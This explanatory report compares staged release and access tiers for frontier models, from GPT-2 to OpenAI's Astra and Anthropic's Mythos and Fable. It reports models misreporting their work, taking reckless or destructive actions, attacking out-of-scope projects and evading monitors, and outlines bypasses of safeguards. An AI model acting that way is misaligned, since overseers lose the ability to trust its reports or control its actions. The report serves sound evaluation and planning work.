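On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could plausibly continue almost any English text. OpenAI published only the smallest of four versions because it worried that people would use the larger ones for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released the other three one at a time over the next nine months. AI companies had held models back before, but with GPT-2 OpenAI made staged release a deliberate method, with research between the steps.

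### GPT-2: four sizes in nine months

The versions differed in their number of parameters, or weights.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Its own staff's tests and judgment |
| May | 355 million | How people used the smallest version, and how soon others might copy the larger ones |
| 20 August | 774 million | First results from outside partners |
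| 5 November | 1.5 billion | More partner research and a detector for GPT-2's text |

In May, OpenAI also began sharing the larger versions privately with researchers. A team at Cornell studied how convincing readers found the text, and one at the Middlebury Institute studied whether extremists could adapt the model. A University of Oregon team examined the model's biases, and a team at the University of Texas at Austin examined whether software could still detect the model's text after someone had retrained it.

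In an early Cornell survey, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real ones from the New York Times. In a later survey that scored credibility out of ten, the 355-million-parameter version got 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest 6.91. OpenAI said in November 2019 that the small difference between the two largest versions made it more inclined to release the largest.

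A test result influenced that step. But OpenAI compared the next model only with the one it had already published, and the bigger jump in credibility had come with the August release. If a company always compares each version only with the one before it, small increases can add up to a large one without any version failing a test.

The Middlebury team retrained GPT-2 on extremist writing and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector recognised text from the largest version about 95% of the time, which the company said was not accurate enough for the detector to be used on its own. If one article in 100 came from GPT-2 and the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human-written articles, only about one flag in six would be correct. OpenAI also looked for misuse and found people discussing it, but no strong evidence that anyone was doing it.

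Critics said the delay achieved little. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2 and put the cost at about $50,000. OpenAI kept withholding its version for more than two months after that, although anyone could download a similar one. Some researchers also called the announcement a publicity stunt and complained that the delay kept academics from studying a model that was said to need study.

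In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues defended staged release as a way to give people time to analyse risks before each step. It gave them about six months before the copy appeared. It is impossible to say whether that prevented any harm, because a harmless model would have left the same lack of evidence. The delay at least caused little disruption, since no one depended on GPT-2.

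### What Astra's steps depended on

The steps in GPT-2's release were irreversible, because OpenAI can't take back a model that people have downloaded. Customers use GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's servers, so the company can tighten the model's safeguards or cut off access after release. But Astra is far more dangerous than GPT-2, and many of the steps in its release came before any customer had access to it.

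In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents running a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not one of them, but OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while it secured its systems. After Astra's own test results came in, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model at that level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

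The table combines that warning with OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the company's tests in detail.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Test or safeguard behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Pause Astra work that lacks the new security controls | Cyber tests and experts' assessments |
| After the two-week pause | Continue smaller-scale work | Isolation, network controls, more monitoring, stricter alignment thresholds |
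| Before release | Let more staff use Astra as a coding agent | Alignment tests that could block use, then a period of restricted use |
| 28 August | Restart a large training run | New safety and security requirements for the training environment |
| 1 September | Designate Astra as Critical | Working attacks on a hardened browser and operating system |
| 3 September | Release to a limited set of organisations | Leaders' decision that the safeguards were sufficient |
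| The days after | Release to paying customers and developers | No separate test announced |
| Later | Open advanced cyber work to more defenders | Use by a small group of testers first, plus checks on each user |

The evidence for the designation was stronger in some places than in others. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks, but OpenAI suspected that some of the flaws were in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then used a different one it had memorized. OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws disclosed between June and August, after Astra's training data ended.

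OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a real browser without hints. It produced a working attack after 29 hours, but on a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. Irregular, an outside security company, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets in its own tests, but OpenAI still chose the stricter classification.

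To release Astra, OpenAI needed evidence that it could stop both attackers who misuse the model and harmful actions that the model takes by itself. In tests with prompts designed to get round its rules, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would still have a 59% chance of getting at least one past Astra. OpenAI therefore adds separate software that scans conversations and blocks dangerous answers.

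To test for unprompted misbehaviour, OpenAI gave each model very hard hacking tasks and placed a tempting but off-limits target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol pursued the target in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Two days later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page reported a rate of 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol in what seems to be the same kind of test.

OpenAI has published these scores without the pass marks. Outsiders know that 91.5% was enough, but not whether 85% would have stopped the release. The company's Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and its leaders decide, so the people who judge the evidence work for the company that wants to sell the model.

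### A step that lasts only days

Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Astra would go first to organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme for cyber defenders, and then to ordinary paying customers "in the coming days". GPT-2's release stages were about three months apart.

A few days can be enough to find common faults but may miss rare ones. Suppose a serious fault occurs once in 10,000 conversations, and the first organisations hold 1,000 conversations a day (both figures are invented). The chance that the fault has appeared is 39% after five days and 95% after thirty. OpenAI could get the same evidence in five days if those organisations held six times as many conversations a day, so the amount of use matters more than the number of days, except for harm that takes weeks to become apparent.

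Astra's first users are vetted defenders, who are probably less likely than the general public to try to misuse it, so OpenAI can learn little about what attackers will do from a first week without incidents. It has to get that evidence before release, from people it hires to attack the model.

Staged release also depends on someone noticing faults. OpenAI monitors Astra's actions and written reasoning, and can pause a task that looks unauthorised. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in that reasoning, and that it sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to try. If this trend continues, OpenAI will learn less from each period of limited use.

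OpenAI made good use of one earlier stage by basing its monitoring of customers' use on the system it had developed while its own staff used Astra. Employees are a convenient first group because a company can watch them closely and stop their work without breaking a contract.

### The cancelled October release

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026, but cancelled the release in late September. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the new version had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one of whether it reported its actions properly.

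OpenAI changed its schedule because of a test result, which the Navy never did when certificates expired. The decision was easier because customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra, as Pentagon units can keep using their current models. It would have been much harder if the old version had stopped working on 1 October.

The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. In the meantime, OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

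It is less clear how GPT-6.2 Astra passed where GPT-6.1 Astra had failed. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI as reporting that the new version did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often left out known obstacles when describing its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this problem in a section headed "Blocker Deception".

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how the model reported its work, then released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was worse than the version already on sale by at least one measure of reporting. GPT-6.1 Astra may have been far worse at reporting, or its problems with authorisation may have been the deciding reason. Because OpenAI has not published a pass mark, outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the existing standard or OpenAI lowered it.

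OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra was easier than before to talk into breaking its rules, and responded by making it refuse more high-risk requests. The Pentagon's waivers seem to lack this kind of compensating control. However, thezvi considers Astra's weakness only partly fixed.

OpenAI has also changed its limits on cyber features. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* reports that GPT-6.2 made available to the public abilities comparable to those of a model that OpenAI had reserved for vetted security teams two weeks earlier. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6.2 Astra」発表 表計算やスライドに強いシゴデキAI* reports that OpenAI tightened its restrictions on risky cyber requests at the same time, so customers may not be able to use all of these abilities. If the abilities are comparable, OpenAI had little time to learn from the vetted teams before the public release. GPT-6.2 Astra appears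 to be the latest public version as of December 2026.

### How long outside testers get

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some of that model's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. That month METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, wrote that it had evaluated OpenAI's o3 model in "a relatively short time".

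Astra's testers faced the same problem. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a nearly final version, two of them with high-speed access. According to the results in OpenAI's system card, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated research task. When the instructions explained the harm inaccurate data would do, it falsified none in 20,000 runs.

Automation lets testers run a very large number of trials in three days. By the arithmetic used for standby equipment, 20,000 clean runs would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.015%. But Astra showed signs of detecting that it was in a test in 41% of Apollo's samples at one setting and 51% at the highest setting. A model that behaves well because it detects a test could pass any number of trials. Apollo concluded that, given how often these signs appeared and how little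 time it had, the low rates were not substantial evidence either way.

More days would have helped Apollo design tests that Astra didn't recognise. Running the existing tests more often would not have stopped Astra from recognising them. A new test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked software projects that were not part of the exercise, for example by trying to slip malicious code into them under a false identity. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, this fell to 2 of 500 runs.

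OpenAI's own test with the planted target had produced no such attempts, but the two tests differ. Astra often suspected that AISI's exercise was simulated, so AISI's result may exaggerate what Astra would do in reality. When Astra went on sale, AISI was still running experiments to find out whether the result was exaggerated.

OpenAI also revised the system card after release. On 9 September, six days after the release, it expanded its account of the limitations of its alignment tests, adding that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions because of an error in the test setup. A hospital that had chosen Astra based on the first version of the card would have had reason to reassess its choice.

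The 30-day government review in the executive order of 2 June 2026 may give official testers a more predictable period, though companies can decline the review.

It is unclear from Astra's public timetable whether its testers had 30 days. OpenAI said in its August warning that it would work with government agencies to test Astra's capabilities, and it released the model 27 days later. If the agencies first received Astra after the warning, they had less than 30 days. They may have received it earlier, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the date.

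A government can also ask for an extra stage. On 26 June, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) announced that, at the US government's request, GPT-5.6 would start as a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners, with general release in the following weeks. OpenAI had told the government who the partners were. OpenAI added this stage because of the request rather than a test result, but the preview could still produce evidence.

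### When a rival releases first

Some laboratories reserve the right to change their safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows this on four conditions. The company must confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

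The 2024 and 2025 versions of Anthropic's safety policy had a similar clause. If another company's model already posed a serious risk, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, on the grounds that it would add little to the danger. It would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework says, more vaguely, that the company's adoption of some measures may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones.

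This reasoning goes back to GPT-2, when OpenAI gave the likelihood that others would copy the model as one reason for releasing the next larger version. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards would stop 95 out of 100 criminals from getting help with cyberattacks. If a rival already sells an equally capable model with no safeguards, all 100 can use that one, so OpenAI's safeguards prevent very few attacks and still inconvenience honest customers.

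That argument covers misuse but not harm that the model does without anyone asking. If Astra broke into another company's systems on its own initiative, as the agents did at Hugging Face, the victim would be no better off because a rival also had a reckless model, and the risks from the two models would add up. A careful clause would therefore let a laboratory relax its limits on what users may ask for but require it to keep its alignment tests and monitoring unchanged. OpenAI's third condition may imply this, but the clause doesn't separate the two kinds of safeguard.

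- Counterpoint: even for misuse, the rival's model has to be about as good and as easy to get. In the weeks after a release, each company is likely to think that the other's model is more dangerous than its own.

In the first section's terms, a rival's release is a form of urgency, and these clauses conditionally allow lighter checks. Laboratories know that competitors will release new models, so OpenAI could decide now which safeguards it would keep regardless of what others do. *Path to Astra* justifies the September release by OpenAI's own safeguards and doesn't mention a rival's model, so there is no sign that the company used the clause for Astra.

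### Finishing the stages before the emergency

Staged release can supply the evidence that a readiness tier requires, but only if there is time between stages to review the results and halt the release if necessary. There won't be time for this once the bank's main model disappears, so the bank has to complete Backup A's staged release beforehand.

OpenAI's stages can't replace the bank's own. They produced evidence the bank needs about whether Astra helps attackers or exceeds its authority, but none about how often it misroutes a fraud report.

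The Astra releases are another reason for the bank to name an exact version. If it had completed its stages with GPT-6 Astra in October, it would know little about how GPT-6.2 Astra reports obstacles. That matters because the bank is trying to avoid an assistant that doesn't report a failed connection to the fraud team. It could keep GPT-6 Astra as Backup A for as long as OpenAI offers it, and meanwhile take GPT-6.2 Astra through the same stages. A bank that had reserved the slot for GPT-6.1 Astra would have had no backup in October, so a short-notice slot should go only to a model that is already available.

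Defenders who need Astra's restricted features have to arrange access in advance, as well as prepare their tests. Daybreak Blue, the tier for advanced cyber work, requires an application or an identity check, and individual members must turn on extra account security. Defenders use demonstration attacks to confirm that a flaw is real. With ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build one, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue. A hospital that applies on the night of an attack will probably have only ordinary access that night.

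## Access tiers: Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to offer to the general public. The model could find software flaws that experts had missed for years and write working attacks on them. Criminals could use that skill to attack systems, and defenders could use it to fix the flaws first. Anthropic had no safeguards that could reliably tell these uses apart, so it gave the model only to selected organisations.

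According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the 11 launch partners were mostly large technology and security companies, such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and CrowdStrike. They also included the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

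The partners mainly searched their own code and open-source code for flaws. Anthropic had done the same before the launch and found, among other flaws, a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem.

By June about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The count is Anthropic's own and doesn't measure how many flaws were fixed. Anthropic then invited about 150 more organisations, many in power, water and healthcare, in over 15 countries. Each had to meet Anthropic's security standards first. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received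 access.

### How dangerous the model was

The UK's AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from scouting the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that the attack would take people 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

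In May AISI reported that a newer version had finished in 6 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to prove an improvement, since two equally good versions would differ by at least three successes about one time in four. But the newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier version had never completed it.

These networks had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The results therefore show that it could take over a small, weakly defended network once inside, but not how it would perform against a well-defended one.

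Partners also had to know which version a test covered. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that partners received the stronger version while some published tests used the weaker one. A partner that relied on those tests would have underestimated the model it had.

### One model sold in two forms

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. They are the same model with different safeguards. A week earlier, the company had written that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release. It had doubled the staff working on them in the month before launch, so the safeguards were presumably almost ready by then, but outsiders can't tell which result led Anthropic to release the model.

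Fable 5's cyber safeguards work in two stages. A monitor reads the model's internal activity and passes anything suspicious to a second AI system, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. Other safeguards cover most biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a safeguard triggers in Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

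When Fable 5's safeguards flag a request, software that connects to the model directly gets a refusal unless its developer has set up a fallback. A bank customer reporting fraud, for example, might paste in a suspicious link or malicious code, and the safeguards might mistake the report for an attack. The bank's test questions should include some messages like that.

Anthropic has kept this arrangement for later versions. The newest pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, perform almost identically outside the restricted subjects. On one test of scientific research, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

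### Which form each test covered

Anthropic ran some tests on one form and some on the other, so customers have to check that a result applies to the form they are using. The table draws on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two June models.

| Question | What Anthropic tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Can it build attacks? | Mythos 5, cyber safeguards off | Working attacks on a part of the Firefox browser in 88% of trials (Opus 4.8: 9%) |
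| Do the safeguards notice? | Fable 5 | They flagged 407 of 410 attack-building runs, after 27 turns on average |
| Can an automated attacker get past them? | Fable 5 | It completed 5% of tasks (Opus 4.8: 57%) |
| Can people get past them? | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Two narrow successes in about 100,000 attempts |
| Does it respond harmlessly to harmful requests? | Both forms | Mythos 5: 97.1%; Fable 5: 96.9% |
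| Does it misbehave unprompted? | Mainly Mythos 5 | Roughly as often as Opus 4.8 |

Anthropic reported no separate cyber scores for Fable 5. The safeguards interrupted the tests so consistently that the company treated Fable 5 as equal to Opus 4.8, the model that takes over when they are triggered. This equivalence holds only as long as nobody gets past the safeguards.

The 100,000 attempts are weaker evidence than so large a number would usually be, because they came from a public competition against a stand-in model, and the contestants couldn't automate their attacks or go back a step after being blocked. AISI's experts attacked the final safeguards on Fable 5 itself. Within hours they had a method that got answers to single harmful questions, and after about two more days they could sometimes get several steps of an attack, though not reliably a whole one. They were still testing when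 Fable 5 went on sale.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The US government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

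Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was routine defensive work. Every other model the company tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. But Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and outsiders have mostly heard its side.

Anthropic cut off Americans as well as foreign nationals because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality on the spot. Some US organisations got Mythos 5 back early, on 26 June, probably in part because Anthropic already knew who they were. Glasswing partners abroad had to wait longer.

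The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable 5 came back the next day, so McCann (2026) counts 19 days in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*.

Most customers could probably go back to whatever they had been using on 8 June, and their tests of it would still have been recent. If the same order had come six months after launch, many would have built software around Fable 5 and not tested their old model since the spring. Fable 5's automatic fallback wouldn't have helped much, because it gives customers some experience of Opus 4.8 but mostly on requests about hacking or biology, which are a poor guide to how well that model would do the rest of their work.

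Glasswing partners may have had a better replacement, since Mythos Preview seems to have stayed available. Mythos 5 and the newer Mythos Preview each succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts at AISI's network attack. A partner who had kept the older model connected after upgrading could have carried on with little loss.

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic had added a safeguard that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Customers therefore had to test the model again. If the safeguard wrongly blocked one request in 200 (an invented figure), the bank's 299-question test would have a 78% chance of catching at least one such error, provided the questions resembled the bank's real traffic.

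Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most powerful models and their safeguards, to quickly report serious ways around the safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. Its account doesn't make clear which of these promises, if any, the government required.

With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, the company is drafting a scale for how serious such a bypass is. It has four criteria:

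- how much the bypass adds to what other tools can already do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

With an agreed scale, a government might respond to a minor bypass by asking for a better safeguard instead of ordering a same-day withdrawal. But it would not be obliged to use the scale. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the settlement as a "fragile truce", so customers should plan for another interruption.

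### How access works now

Since 6 October 2026, security teams have applied for one of three access tiers. The details below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as it stood in early December.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware | Authorised test attacks | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
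| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Main evidence | Proof of identity, description of the work | The same, plus proof of expertise such as an accreditation | The same, plus authority to test such systems |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Anthropic relaxes more of its cyber safeguards in the higher tiers. In every tier, it bans some activities, such as extortion and the mass destruction of data, and keeps its biology safeguards on. Anthropic and the US government together review every application for Specialized Access.

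By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days, and its staff can review conversations that automatic monitors flag. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees a breach of its policies. An earlier version of its *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons for rejecting an applicant, including doubts about the applicant's identity and the risk that a government could force the applicant to hand over access. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

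Some of these rules could disable a backup system. Software often connects to a model with an API key, a kind of password. Until 15 December 2026, Defense Access accepts only keys that expire within seven days, and after that it accepts no keys. If a company renewed the key on its standby system only at each monthly test, the system would be unable to connect for about 23 of every 30 days. Anthropic recommends switching to a sign-in method that doesn't rely on stored keys.

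If an organisation that manages its access through Anthropic's developer console exceeds the user limit for Red Team Access, all its teams lose the special access until it removes someone. If a security chief with 73 approved users added five more during an attack, all 78 would lose that access.

### Whether a few should go first

The case for selective access is that defenders had limited time to prepare. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. Safeguards fit for a general release were ready nine weeks after Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had made everyone wait for them, defenders would have had nine fewer weeks.

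In the first section's inequality, the nine weeks are *t* and the daily harm from leaving flaws unfixed is *D*. Keeping most criminals away from the model reduces the expected harm from releasing it early, even without further testing. This is a more careful way to lighten checks when deployment is urgent, because Anthropic restricted access to compensate for the missing safeguard.

How much defenders gained depends on how fast they could fix the flaws they found. The 10,000 flaws come to about 200 per partner. At a hypothetical rate of two a day, a team would need 100 days to check and fix them, assuming the model found no more in the meantime. CyberScoop cites a joint warning from three security organisations that attackers with AI will soon find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can fix them. That makes an early start more valuable, but it also suggests that many partners needed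 more people to fix flaws rather than a longer list of them.

One objection is that selection favours large firms. The first partners included some of the richest companies in the world, and Glasswing members moved into Specialized Access without a new review, while newcomers to that tier face the longest review. Anthropic has partly addressed this by opening Defense Access to individuals and announcing, in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, $35 million in credits for groups that help open-source projects with security. Small organisations also benefit when Microsoft or Apple fixes a flaw, as long as they install the update. But Microsoft is unlikely to examine software that a small water company wrote for its own pumps.

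Vetted users can also let others in. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a handful of people from a private online forum gained access to it, according to Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). They reportedly didn't use it for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. Fortune (2026) reported that one member of the group worked for a contractor.

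The risk grows with the number of members. If each organisation had a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in (an invented figure), the chance of at least one doing so in a year would be 39% with 50 members and 87% with 200. Anthropic can cut off a stolen account, unlike a stolen copy of the model, but only after it notices the intruder.

Restricting access to a model does not make it more reliable. Mythos 5's system card includes examples of the model telling staff that a new software release was healthy without checking properly, and claiming to have tested work from end to end when it hadn't. The model also sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal. A power company with the highest level of access gets a model with the same faults and fewer blocks on what it may do.

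- Counterpoint: experts are more likely to spot a bad answer, so the same error rate may do less harm in their hands. But an expert in the middle of an attack has little time to check.

### Permission and readiness

Some organisations have to deal with both access tiers, which determine who may use a system, and readiness tiers, which concern whether the system will work when those users need it.

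Suppose a water company needs to start analysing malware with Mythos 5.2 within an hour of an attack. Approval for Defense Access takes about two days, and customers of outside cloud providers then wait about five more working days for Mythos. The company therefore needs approval well before any attack, as defenders do for Astra's restricted features. It also has to test Mythos 5.2 on its own equipment and old malware samples, because Anthropic checked the company's identity and security but not how well the model works with that equipment.

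A company with thirty days' notice could wait until after the call to do all of this. If it needed Red Team Access, it would wait two weeks for a decision and another week for Mythos, leaving nine days for testing and repairs. But Anthropic says these reviews currently take longer than two weeks, so the company would be wise to apply before the call, even if it tested afterward.

A company needs permission to use a model before it can test it, and that permission tends to stay valid longer than the test results. Access granted in October for Mythos 5.1 now covers Mythos 5.2 without a new application, but tests of the old version may not apply to the new one. For example, an early version of Mythos 5 failed to complete Cooling Tower in AISI's tests, although the newer Mythos Preview had sometimes finished it. AISI drew no strong conclusion from this, but a power company that had chosen Mythos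 Preview for its skill with industrial equipment would have had good reason to test Mythos 5 before switching.
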